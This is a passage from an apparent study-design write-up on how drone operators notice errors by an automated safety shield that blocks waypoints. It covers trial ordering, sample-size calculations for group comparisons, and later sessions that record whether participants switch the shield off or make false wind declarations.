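The first wrong block should come after a long run of correct ones. If one block in five were wrong, participants would soon learn to look for errors, and the test would overestimate how well operators notice a rare fault. Some later trials should leave an unsafe waypoint open, for example because the briefing mentions a heavy payload that the shield does not account for. These trials would show whether participants still check waypoints for themselves.

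### How many people the test needs

Suppose 60% of people without a reason respond correctly to the first wrong block, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 80% with the longest message. This takes about 82 people per group, or 246 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation covers one comparison between two groups, and other plans need more people:

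| Difference to detect | Comparisons | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | One | 82 |
| 60% to 80% | Each message with no reason (two) | 99 |
| 60% to 80% | Every pair of groups (three) | 109 |
| 60% to 70% | One | 356 |

The rows with several comparisons use a stricter significance level for each, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. With only 20 people per group, as in the firefighting study, researchers would detect a rise from 60% to 80% just over a quarter of the time.

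Few organisations could recruit 246 professional drone operators. One option is to run the full test with trained novices and then repeat part of it with professionals. The prediction questions suit a smaller study because each person can answer many of them. With ten questions per person and a correlation of 0.3 between answers from the same person, about 31 people per group would be enough for one comparison. Each person experiences a first wrong block only once, so repeated measurements cannot reduce the number of people needed to study it. The professionals should still face one, because expertise affected the results of several of the studies above.

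The researchers would need to measure workarounds and skill in separate sessions. In one, participants could switch the shield off, or relax the battery limit by declaring a route sheltered from the wind. The researchers would record how often participants did either and whether their declarations were true. In the last session, everyone would fly without a shield, and their score would be the number of moves that took the drone outside the winning region. To find out whether the shield itself reduces skill, the researchers would need a fourth group that had flown without it from the start.
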